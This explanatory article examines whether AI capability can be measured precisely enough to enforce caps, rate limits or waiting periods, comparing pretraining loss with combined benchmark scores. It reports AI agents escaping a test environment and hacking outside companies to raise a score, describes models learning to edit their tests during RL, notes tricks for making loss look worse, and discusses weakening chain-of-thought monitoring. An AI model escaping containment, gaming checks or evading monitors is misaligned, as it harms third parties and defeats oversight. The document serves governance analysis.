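# Can the growth of AI capability be measured precisely enough to hold it to a set rate?

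## What holding AI progress to a set rate would require

Metering AI progress means holding the growth of AI capability to a stated rate. Somebody measures how capable each new model is, compares the gain with what a rule permits, and acts on the result. Metering would apply to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and to the handful of companies that build them. It requires a scale of capability, and researchers disagree about whether a good enough one exists. Some would track the error a model makes when it predicts text. Others would combine the results of many tests into a single score. Still others would leave capability unmeasured and limit what goes into building models, such as computing power. A few doubt that any scale of general capability is good enough to set a rate.

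Events in the summer of 2026 made the question practical. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had more than 1,200 signers a day after publication, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). The signers wanted mechanisms for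 later use, as Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. He proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". His second essay, in November, outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI that helps to build its successors.

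On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the text-prediction error of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed it as a measure for all developers. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presented Anthropic's own curve and listed the drawbacks of basing a limit on this measure.

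### How developers make and test a frontier model

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. Developers build it in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text and code, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Its average error on text it has not seen is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards it for doing them well. Kaplan's examples of what models learn in this stage include solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 this way, pretraining it from scratch and then running an RL stage designed to keep improving it over many thousands of steps. Pretraining loss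 does not reflect the gains from RL, because developers measure it before RL begins.

A model's capability can keep rising after training ends. The same model can solve more problems if a developer connects it to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, or lets it spend more computing time on each answer. Any measurement of its capability therefore depends on the tools and computing time the tester allowed, even if these are not stated.

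Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer knows it roughly in advance, which makes it attractive to regulators, but it does not determine capability, because better methods (algorithmic progress) achieve the same capability with less compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, it might contain 500 automatically checked programming problems and score a model by the share it solves. Every benchmark has a maximum score, and once the best models all score near it, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers call this saturation.

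### Cap, rate limit and waiting period

Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, "The problem with getting pacing done is that no one knows what that means." Much of the confusion comes from treating three rules as one, even though they require very different things of a measuring scale.

A cap is a level on some measure that developers may not pass until they meet a condition. Pachocki proposed one under which developers would commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not say where the limit should sit or when it should start. To enforce a cap, a regulator only needs to know which side of the limit a model falls on. The scale therefore has to put models in the right order near that point, but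 the distance from 40 to 50 does not have to represent as much progress as the distance from 90 to 100.

A rate limit permits a set gain per year, so equal steps on the scale have to represent equal gains in capability. Otherwise the limit will unintentionally be stricter in some years than in others. Pachocki's yardstick is perplexity or cross-entropy loss, which he treats as equivalent. For a cap they are, since perplexity is the exponential of the loss and both rank models identically. A cap at a loss of 0.85 is the same as one at a perplexity of 2.34. But whether a model breaches a rate limit can depend on which measure is used. Suppose that loss falls from 1.0 to 0.9 in one year and from 0.9 to 0.8 in the next. Progress measured in loss is equal in both years, but perplexity falls by 0.26 in the first and 0.23 in the second, so a perplexity limit of 0.25 a year would be breached only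 in the first year. Choosing between the two measures requires some outside reason to think that one of them tracks capability in even steps.

Any claim about acceleration depends on the same assumption, because it compares rates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. That figure also describes the growth of capability only if a given drop in loss adds as much capability at the low end of the scale as it did higher up.

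A waiting period is a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to help build its successors. It requires the least measurement. Anthropic's voluntary version applies to each model that "advances the frontier" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so the company has to decide only whether a model is more capable than the last. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines such a lag in two ways. The first lets a developer use only models at least a set number of months old for AI research, which requires knowing only when each model was trained. The second sets a cutoff date that many months back and lets the developer use only models no more capable than those it had trained by then, which requires ranking models by capability. A law that applies to a "significantly"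 more capable model, as Amodei's outline does in Parekh's summary (2026, *AI*), requires more measurement, because someone must decide how large a gain is significant, which is also part of the problem with a rate limit.

A waiting period requires less measurement but gives less control. Anthropic has adopted a period of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That period alone would allow about 26 generations of models a year, and it does not limit how much better each could be than the one before.

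The labels used in public debate do not match these distinctions. Amodei's "speed limit" is a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists an item called "pacing the frontier of AI", which Parekh describes as capability thresholds that block models that lack matching gains in safety and security, so it is a set of caps. Of these labels, the September phrase about limits on the rate of progress reads most naturally as a rate limit.

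A series of caps can also come close to a rate limit. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. A list of capability levels with earliest permitted dates would do that. Pachocki's successive limits use milestones instead of dates, so their pace would depend on how fast safety research moves. Regulators could enforce either without an evenly spaced scale. But whoever writes the list still has to choose how far apart to set the levels, and that choice is close to a guess when equal steps on the scale don't represent equal gains in capability.

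### Four requirements

A rate limit works only if the scale means the same thing over time and between developers. Differences in how models split text into tokens can distort the scale. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a sentence, with a total error of 9 units, but one splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15. Their average errors per token are 0.9 and 0.6, so the second model looks far stronger. Within hours of Pachocki's proposal, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI researchers answered that the adjustment was not hard. A second obstacle is that each company measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.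 A rate limit applies to slopes, so this is less of a problem than it sounds, provided that each developer keeps its own measure fixed and a given slope represents the same gain at both.

It is hard to keep a measure of AI capability fixed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Test scores have a similar problem, because testers must replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones and then join the old scale to the new. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Comparing developers also matters for fairness, because a company that trails the frontier can improve very fast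 without moving it. A rule that treated this catching up as a breach would protect the leader.

The measurement error must also be small compared with the permitted increase in capability. Error arises because a test has a finite number of tasks, a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and two testers may give it different tools. An error of a few points hardly matters for judging whether models have improved since 2023, but it is too large for a regulator who needs to know whether one company's models have improved by 3 points or by 4 since the spring.

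A model's gain must also be predictable before its developer trains it, because by the time anyone can measure the gain, the company has already used the compute and has the model. Amodei's outline, as Parekh summarizes it, calls for a risk assessment each time a frontier model starts training, when there is nothing yet to test. A rule could apply after training instead, with a longer wait for a company that overshot, but it would punish jumps without preventing them. Forecasting the number is also only part of the task, since Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss enters a certain range but writes that he does not know what they will be.

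Finally, an outsider must be able to check the reading. Amodei calls outside evaluators with employee-like access the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sorts pacing proposals under four headings, one of which is what needs to be verified. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) is about limits on compute, but two of its conditions also apply to a capability scale. The definition should hold up when companies reframe their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how it applies. A capability scale would be unusually vulnerable to manipulation, because developers who now profit from high scores would profit from low ones under a rate limit, and it is much easier to make a model fail a test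 than to make it pass.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule permits a gain of 12 points a year on some capability scale, and a developer releases a model every three months. A developer that keeps exactly to the rule gains 3 points per release. Suppose too that each reading has a standard error of 2 points, so that about two readings in three fall within 2 points of the true value. (All these numbers are invented.)

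A gain is the difference between two readings. If each reading has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 2² + 2², or about 2.8 points, which is nearly as large as the gain. A developer progressing at exactly the permitted rate will appear to have made no progress or gone backwards about one time in seven, and will appear to have exceeded twice that rate equally often.

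A regulator who wants to accuse a compliant developer at most one time in twenty must therefore set the threshold at a measured excess of about 4.7 points (1.645 times 2.8). A developer progressing at twice the allowed rate exceeds its allowance by only 3 points per release, so one release is not enough to show a violation. The excess grows with each release, but the error in comparing the latest model with the starting one stays at 2.8 points. The table gives the first quarterly release at which the true excess passes the regulator's threshold.

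| True gain per year (12 permitted) | Standard error of 2 points | Standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (double) | 6 months | 3 months |
| 18 (50% over) | 12 months | 6 months |
| 15 (25% over) | 21 months | 12 months |
| 13.2 (10% over) | 48 months | 24 months |

These times are optimistic. At six months, a regulator would still miss the double-speed developer by chance about one time in three. Repeating the check at every release also adds a risk of a false accusation each time, up to one in five over a year. Using all the readings, not just the first and last, helps somewhat. Halving the error helps more, but where the error comes from the limited number of tasks, this requires four times as many tasks. These figures also depend on a scale that does not drift. If scores rose by 3 points a year for reasons unrelated to capability, a compliant developer would appear to be 25% over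 the set rate.

Using this instrument, a regulator would have a decent chance of detecting within a year that the pace had doubled. A developer whose pace was 25% over the limit would have released seven models before the excess became detectable.

The same readings are good enough for the other two rules. Under a cap, only models within about 3 points of the limit are in doubt. A waiting period depends on ranking each model against its predecessor, and rankings based on these readings would be wrong about one time in seven. A regulator could avoid those errors by presuming that every new model is stronger than the last, though this would occasionally impose an unnecessary wait.

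## The case for pretraining loss as the measure

Pachocki argues for using pretraining loss to measure capability. Developers use many techniques, he writes, but most of them harness intelligence that pretraining, a much simpler process, has already produced. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which he treats as equivalent to learning to compress it. If he is right, most progress in AI is progress in building better predictors, and pretraining loss measures that progress directly.

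Prediction amounts to compression because likelier events can be given shorter codes. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that an ideal code uses one bit for an event with a probability of one half, two bits for a probability of one quarter, and about ten bits for one in a thousand. A program can therefore use a language model's probabilities to compress a text, and the better the model predicts the text, the smaller the file. The first reductions in file size come from spelling and grammar, and later ones are harder to find. Predicting the last line of a worked calculation requires something equivalent to doing the calculation, and working out what a program is for helps in predicting its next line. As a model's predictions improve, it may therefore gain abilities that nobody set out to teach it, and Pachocki believes this is the main way surprising new capabilities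 emerge.

The record so far is consistent with this. Loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as loss has fallen. But developers were also improving RL and tools during those years, so we cannot tell from the timing alone how much of each advance came from pretraining.

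Loss also avoids saturation, at least for now, because models can still get better at predicting text. Loss must have a lower limit, because no model can predict a random password or a programmer's arbitrary choice of name, but nobody knows what that limit is.

Pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods, which training compute does not. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who for this reason thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Loss also reflects these improvements whether people or AI systems did the research, which matters if the aim is to pace AI that helps build its successors.

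OpenAI mainly checks on its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reported that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. On this view, a falling loss signals both that models are becoming more capable and that developers are becoming less able to monitor them.

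### How to calculate loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the start of the sentence, looks up the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next, and does the same at every position. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

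L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens scored, xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token based on the tokens before it. Researchers call L the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is its exponential, e^L, which is why OpenAI's chart labels the loss "log-perplexity".

Suppose a model has read "I" and must predict the other three words, each of which is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

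| Token | Probability | Loss (−ln p) | Bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.303 | 3.322 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.916 | 1.322 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 2.996 | 4.322 |
| Total | | 6.215 | 8.966 |

The model's average loss is 6.215 ÷ 3, or 2.07, and its perplexity is about 7.9. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about eight equally likely tokens.

The losses that OpenAI published are much lower, partly because they were measured on computer code, which is highly repetitive. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens is about 40%. A few very bad guesses can pull this mean down sharply. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where the mean is about 50% and perplexity is about 2. That range is extrapolated from recent progress, and nothing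 in the mathematics makes a perplexity of 2 a threshold for any ability.

### Models that split text differently

Loss per token is not comparable between models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose a second model splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and gives "choc" a probability of 0.0556 and then "olate" a probability of 0.9. Their product is 0.05, the probability the first model gave to the whole word, so the two models predict the sentence equally well and have the same total loss. But the second model's total is divided by four tokens instead of three, so its loss per token is 1.55 and its perplexity 4.7, against 2.07 and 7.9 for the first.

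The remedy is to divide the total by something that does not depend on the tokenizer. The usual choice is the number of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. A letter or space in English takes one byte. If B is the number of bytes in the text, then

bits per byte = (L × N) ÷ (B × ln 2)

where dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts natural logarithms to bits. The three scored words, with the spaces before them, occupy 22 bytes. For the first model the formula gives (2.07 × 3) ÷ (22 × 0.693), and for the second (1.55 × 4) ÷ (22 × 0.693). Both come to 0.41 bits per byte. Since plain text takes 8 bits per byte, either model could shrink these words about twentyfold. A tester who prefers to keep one company's tokens as the unit can multiply the other model's loss by the ratio of token counts: 1.55 × 4/3 is 2.07.

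This correction answers Davidmanheim's objection about Anthropic's models using more tokens for the same text. Without it, those models would look much closer to any fixed limit. If one model has a loss of 0.90 per token, and a second predicts the same text equally well but needs 30% more tokens (an invented figure), the second model's loss per token is 0.90 ÷ 1.3, or 0.69. That is inside Pachocki's window, although the second model is no better at predicting text than the first.

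Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researchers who called the adjustment easy, added that the company had not made a specific proposal. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, and developers already make this conversion. Marin, an open project for building language models, documents a tool that lets each model split the same documents into tokens in its own way, assigns the losses back to the bytes, and reports bits per byte. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint was that a company that wants a common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

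No conversion can correct for scoring models on different texts, and each company currently scores its models on its own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. Testing on code might overstate general progress, as a critic of OpenAI's chart pointed out, because recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this by scoring open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, each drawn from three datasets newer than the models' training data. Results on the three mixes correlated strongly, though results on single datasets did not always. A shared test should therefore draw on several sources, but it probably matters little whether they are mostly code.

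A deeper limit is that perplexity applies only to models that predict text in order. It is not well defined for models that learn by filling in blanks, according to Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*. Larsen and his co-authors raise this as a practical problem, since a company might switch to filling in blanks, or to predicting several tokens at once, for good reasons. An auditor would then have to decide what counts as the model's loss.

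### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham describe losses that OpenAI published for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of code from its own codebase. OpenAI held this code out of the training data, and because the code is private, the models are also unlikely to have trained on copies from the web. However, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the set is small.

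Progress on the chart is uneven. GPT-5.2 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Loss falls quickly only from GPT-5.3 on. Some early progress may be hidden if OpenAI did not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens for the same text raises the loss per token.

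Pachocki based his expectation about the window from 0.68 to 0.70 on this trend. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Pachocki also expects models in the window to be harder to audit and more often aware of being tested. He argues that before anyone uses such models, developers should agree on how to evaluate them and how to attack each model's safety case, which is the developer's argument that the model is safe to use.

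His common limits would go further. Developers would have to reach a milestone before crossing one, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought, which is his example. He would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so he does not propose relying on loss alone.

He also concedes four difficulties that Larsen and his co-authors list. One is that loss is hard to compare between companies, though converting it to bits per byte and using a shared dataset would largely solve this. Another is that loss isn't tied to any evaluation a developer could act on. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a bank. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

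Pachocki also acknowledges that the floor of the scale is unknown. This is harmless for a cap but matters a great deal for a rate limit. Suppose loss falls from 0.904, GPT-4o's level, to 0.70. If the lowest achievable loss on this code is 0.6, developers have removed two thirds of the removable error. If it is 0.3, they have removed one third. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true floor, so nobody can say whether a drop of 0.05 is a larger step at 0.70 than at 0.90. Larsen and his co-authors dismiss both the unknown floor and the detachment from evaluations as problems about when to slow down, and they think the time has already come. That answer works for the simple rule they analyze, under which companies would train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, but it does not help anyone choose a permitted rate.

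The remaining difficulty is that loss does not account for advances outside pretraining, and Kaplan made it the center of his reply.

### Kaplan's objection

Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and loss "an excellent research tool", useful, for example, for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He answered with Anthropic's own curve, which runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The November model has a much lower loss and is well ahead of Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, in overall capability. In that case loss and capability moved together, as Pachocki would expect.

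They have often moved separately. Kaplan compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. oaoage gives these figures from his essay:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
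| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

OpenAI used large amounts of RL to train o1 and o3 to reason before answering. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss fell by only 0.002. The three Claude models gained 10 points with almost no change in loss.

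A cap set at any loss between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. A cap needs a measure that ranks models correctly near the limit, and loss ranks these two in the wrong order. If a waiting period had used loss to identify models that advance the frontier, it would have had similar trouble with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was hardly an advance on 3.5 by this measure. A rate limit based on loss would have registered almost no growth at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

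The same table gives Pachocki some support. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the long RL training that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. So loss can rank models whose training after pretraining was similar, but it becomes misleading when that training differs. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's own summary that a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be able to do, but not the most. A model with a mediocre loss may therefore be far more capable than its loss suggests. This makes loss poorly suited to a safety limit, since a regulator mostly needs assurance that a model is not too capable.

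Ivanov estimated how much progress a loss cap would miss, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the tokenizer-adjusted loss of its pretrained base. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace continued with no improvement in pretraining. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a loss cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

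Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over, particularly once a cap is in force. Companies barred from better pretraining would move people and computing power into RL, which would make the remaining pace faster than 52%. But some of those 6.9 points may come from training aimed at the kinds of problems benchmarks contain, in which case real ability grew more slowly.

Raschka's description of the training stages suggests that the pretrained model might set a ceiling on what RL can achieve. In his account, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. If so, gains from RL on a fixed base should eventually run out, and a cap on loss would cap capability after a delay. But the ceiling may be too high to matter. Larsen and his co-authors find it plausible that RL and related methods alone could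 turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build still smarter systems despite the cap. The losses of o1 and o3 show only that any ceiling is at least 22 AECI points above GPT-4o.

### Whether a cap would push work into RL

Kaplan also worries that a cap on loss would lead companies to put more effort into RL, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports. He thinks RL carries a greater risk of producing models that behave in ways people don't intend. Faisal says the likely result is smaller pretrained models that get more training afterward.

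In RL, a model practices in environments, which are simulated tasks with a scoring rule, and learns whatever earns a high score. If the rule is flawed, the model can learn to exploit it. For example, if a program is scored by tests that the model can edit, the model can learn to change the tests. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to oaoage, Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

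Pachocki's September essay partly agrees with him. Pachocki writes that a model that starts out with well-intentioned reasoning can learn to distort it if trained enough on very hard objectives. But the essay also argues against him. The abilities that reasoning models gain from RL depend heavily on the chain of thought, so a monitor that reads it can observe those abilities in use, provided that the developer never rewards or punishes the reasoning itself. Pachocki warns that such monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because pretraining has improved.

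So pushing work from pretraining into RL might produce models that are more likely to misbehave but easier to catch. Neither man gives a measurement that would show whether the easier detection outweighs the added misbehavior. The answer would also depend on the rule, because a developer under a loss cap that also had to meet standards for its RL environments would have less room to replace pretraining with risky RL.

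### The defence of an incomplete measure

Larsen and colleagues accept almost every objection to a perplexity limit but still support the limit. They argue that missing the advances outside pretraining makes the proposal incomplete, but harmful only if it crowds out better rules. They think crowding out is less likely to matter than the benefit of having a real standard, to which companies could later add limits on other kinds of progress. They also expect that people would notice flagrant cases of deliberate distortion and amend the standard. Ivanov's estimate indicates what would be at stake in the meantime, and he points out that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing and may even be the right amount.

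Larsen and his co-authors answer the complaint that loss misses RL better than they answer Kaplan's claim that a cap would drive companies toward RL. A cap on pretraining loss does some good if companies don't shift toward RL in response. If they all do, and RL is more dangerous, the cap may do harm, and calling it incomplete does not answer that objection. Larsen and his co-authors do say that a durable slowdown would have to include more than perplexity limits, and they would much prefer a version that restricted the build-up of unused algorithmic progress. Even their support for the simple version assumes that a reasonable third party would adjudicate it, and Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

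The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss alongside measures taken after training, the first of which is a score for overall capability.

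## The case for a combined capability score

Kaplan wants developers who pace themselves to measure the finished model as well as the pretrained one, because any harm will come from what the model can do after RL, with tools and time to reason. The measurements come mainly from two outside groups. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes ECI, and METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

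Kaplan also thinks a developer would find it harder to disguise the capability of a finished model than its pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, he lists several ways to make pretraining loss look worse without weakening the model that comes out of RL, such as changing how the training adjustments shrink toward the end of pretraining or training on other objectives alongside next-token prediction. A developer loses almost nothing by using these tricks, because no customer pays for a low loss. To get a low score for overall capability, it would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie than one of these tricks. The argument is weaker for models that a company keeps to itself, such as Anthropic's strongest, because no customer sees how well they perform.

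Since nobody can test a finished model before it exists, Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning.

No single benchmark can measure the growth of AI capability over several years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. On WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, o1 and o3 would both probably get close to full marks. A measure that covers several years therefore has to combine many tests, even though most models have taken only some of them.

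### Putting different tests on one scale

Schools and examination boards have the same problem when students sit different papers, and psychologists developed item response theory to solve it. The theory estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students at the same time, on the same scale. Ho and colleagues apply this idea to whole benchmarks. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

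score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Models far below that point score close to 0%, and models far above it score close to 100%, so the benchmark separates models well only when their abilities are near its difficulty.

The slope determines how wide that middle is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Rising from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of ten percentage points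 can therefore represent very different amounts of progress on different benchmarks, so averaging raw scores would not work.

Turning the formula around gives a model's ability from its score p:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) ÷ α

This makes it possible to compare two models that share no test, provided that a third model has taken both. Suppose model A has taken only test X and model B only test Y, while model M has taken both, and suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1. (The models and numbers are invented.)

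| Test | Model | Score | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 62% | 0.5 | 5 |
| X | M | 82% | 1.5 | 15 |
| Y | M | 27% | −1.0 | −10 |
| Y | B | 50% | 0 | 0 |

On test X, M is 10 points above A. On test Y, B is 10 points above M. So B is 20 points above A. B's raw score on Y is lower than A's on X because Y is a much harder test. If A's ability is 130, then M's is 140 and B's is 150, and the difficulty is 125 for X and 150 for Y.

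The result depends on the slopes. If the slope of Y were 0.05, the same scores would put B 20 points above M and 30 above A. The result also depends on M being equally good at both kinds of task. If M is weak at whatever Y tests, Y will look harder than it is and B will look more capable than it is. Having many models take both tests reduces both risks.

In practice nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A program then adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible. It used no data on release dates or compute, so the steady growth in the results does not come from an assumption that AI improves over time.

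The resulting order of models broadly matches what people find when they use them. But the method gives each model only one ability score, and models have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second factor after general capability. Models that scored high on this factor, which the analyst called "Claudiness", tended to be good at code and poor at vision and mathematics.

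This specialization matters more for a safety rule than for a league table. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialized models may have a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly to break into computer systems could therefore stay under a limit on general capability and still be more dangerous than models that exceed it.

The choice of benchmarks affects what the score measures. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score, not the results on single questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. They think their own selection probably leans toward subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. A regulator could choose different benchmarks or give more weight to the ones it trusts, and the method would still work if enough models had taken them, but the score would measure a somewhat different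 ability.

### How ECI fixes its numbers

Whoever builds the scale has to choose its starting point and unit, much as the Celsius scale was set using the freezing and boiling points of water, because the formula does not determine them. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope.

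Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them. In the original paper, those two models had abilities of 1.81 and 2.65, and o3 had 2.51. Since o3 lies 83% of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, its ECI should be about 146.7, and Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025 gives 146.8. Ho and colleagues also estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points.

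Epoch AI now fits the scale with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best one. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end carry little information. It reports the average of the plausible values and a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, according to the statistical model. The table below shows the ranges Epoch AI published with its scores at the end of 2025.

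| Model | ECI | Published range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 150.3 | 148.8 to 152.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | none (fixed) | – |
| o3 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | 131.4 to 139.3 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 18.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 65.6 to 100.6 | 35.0 |

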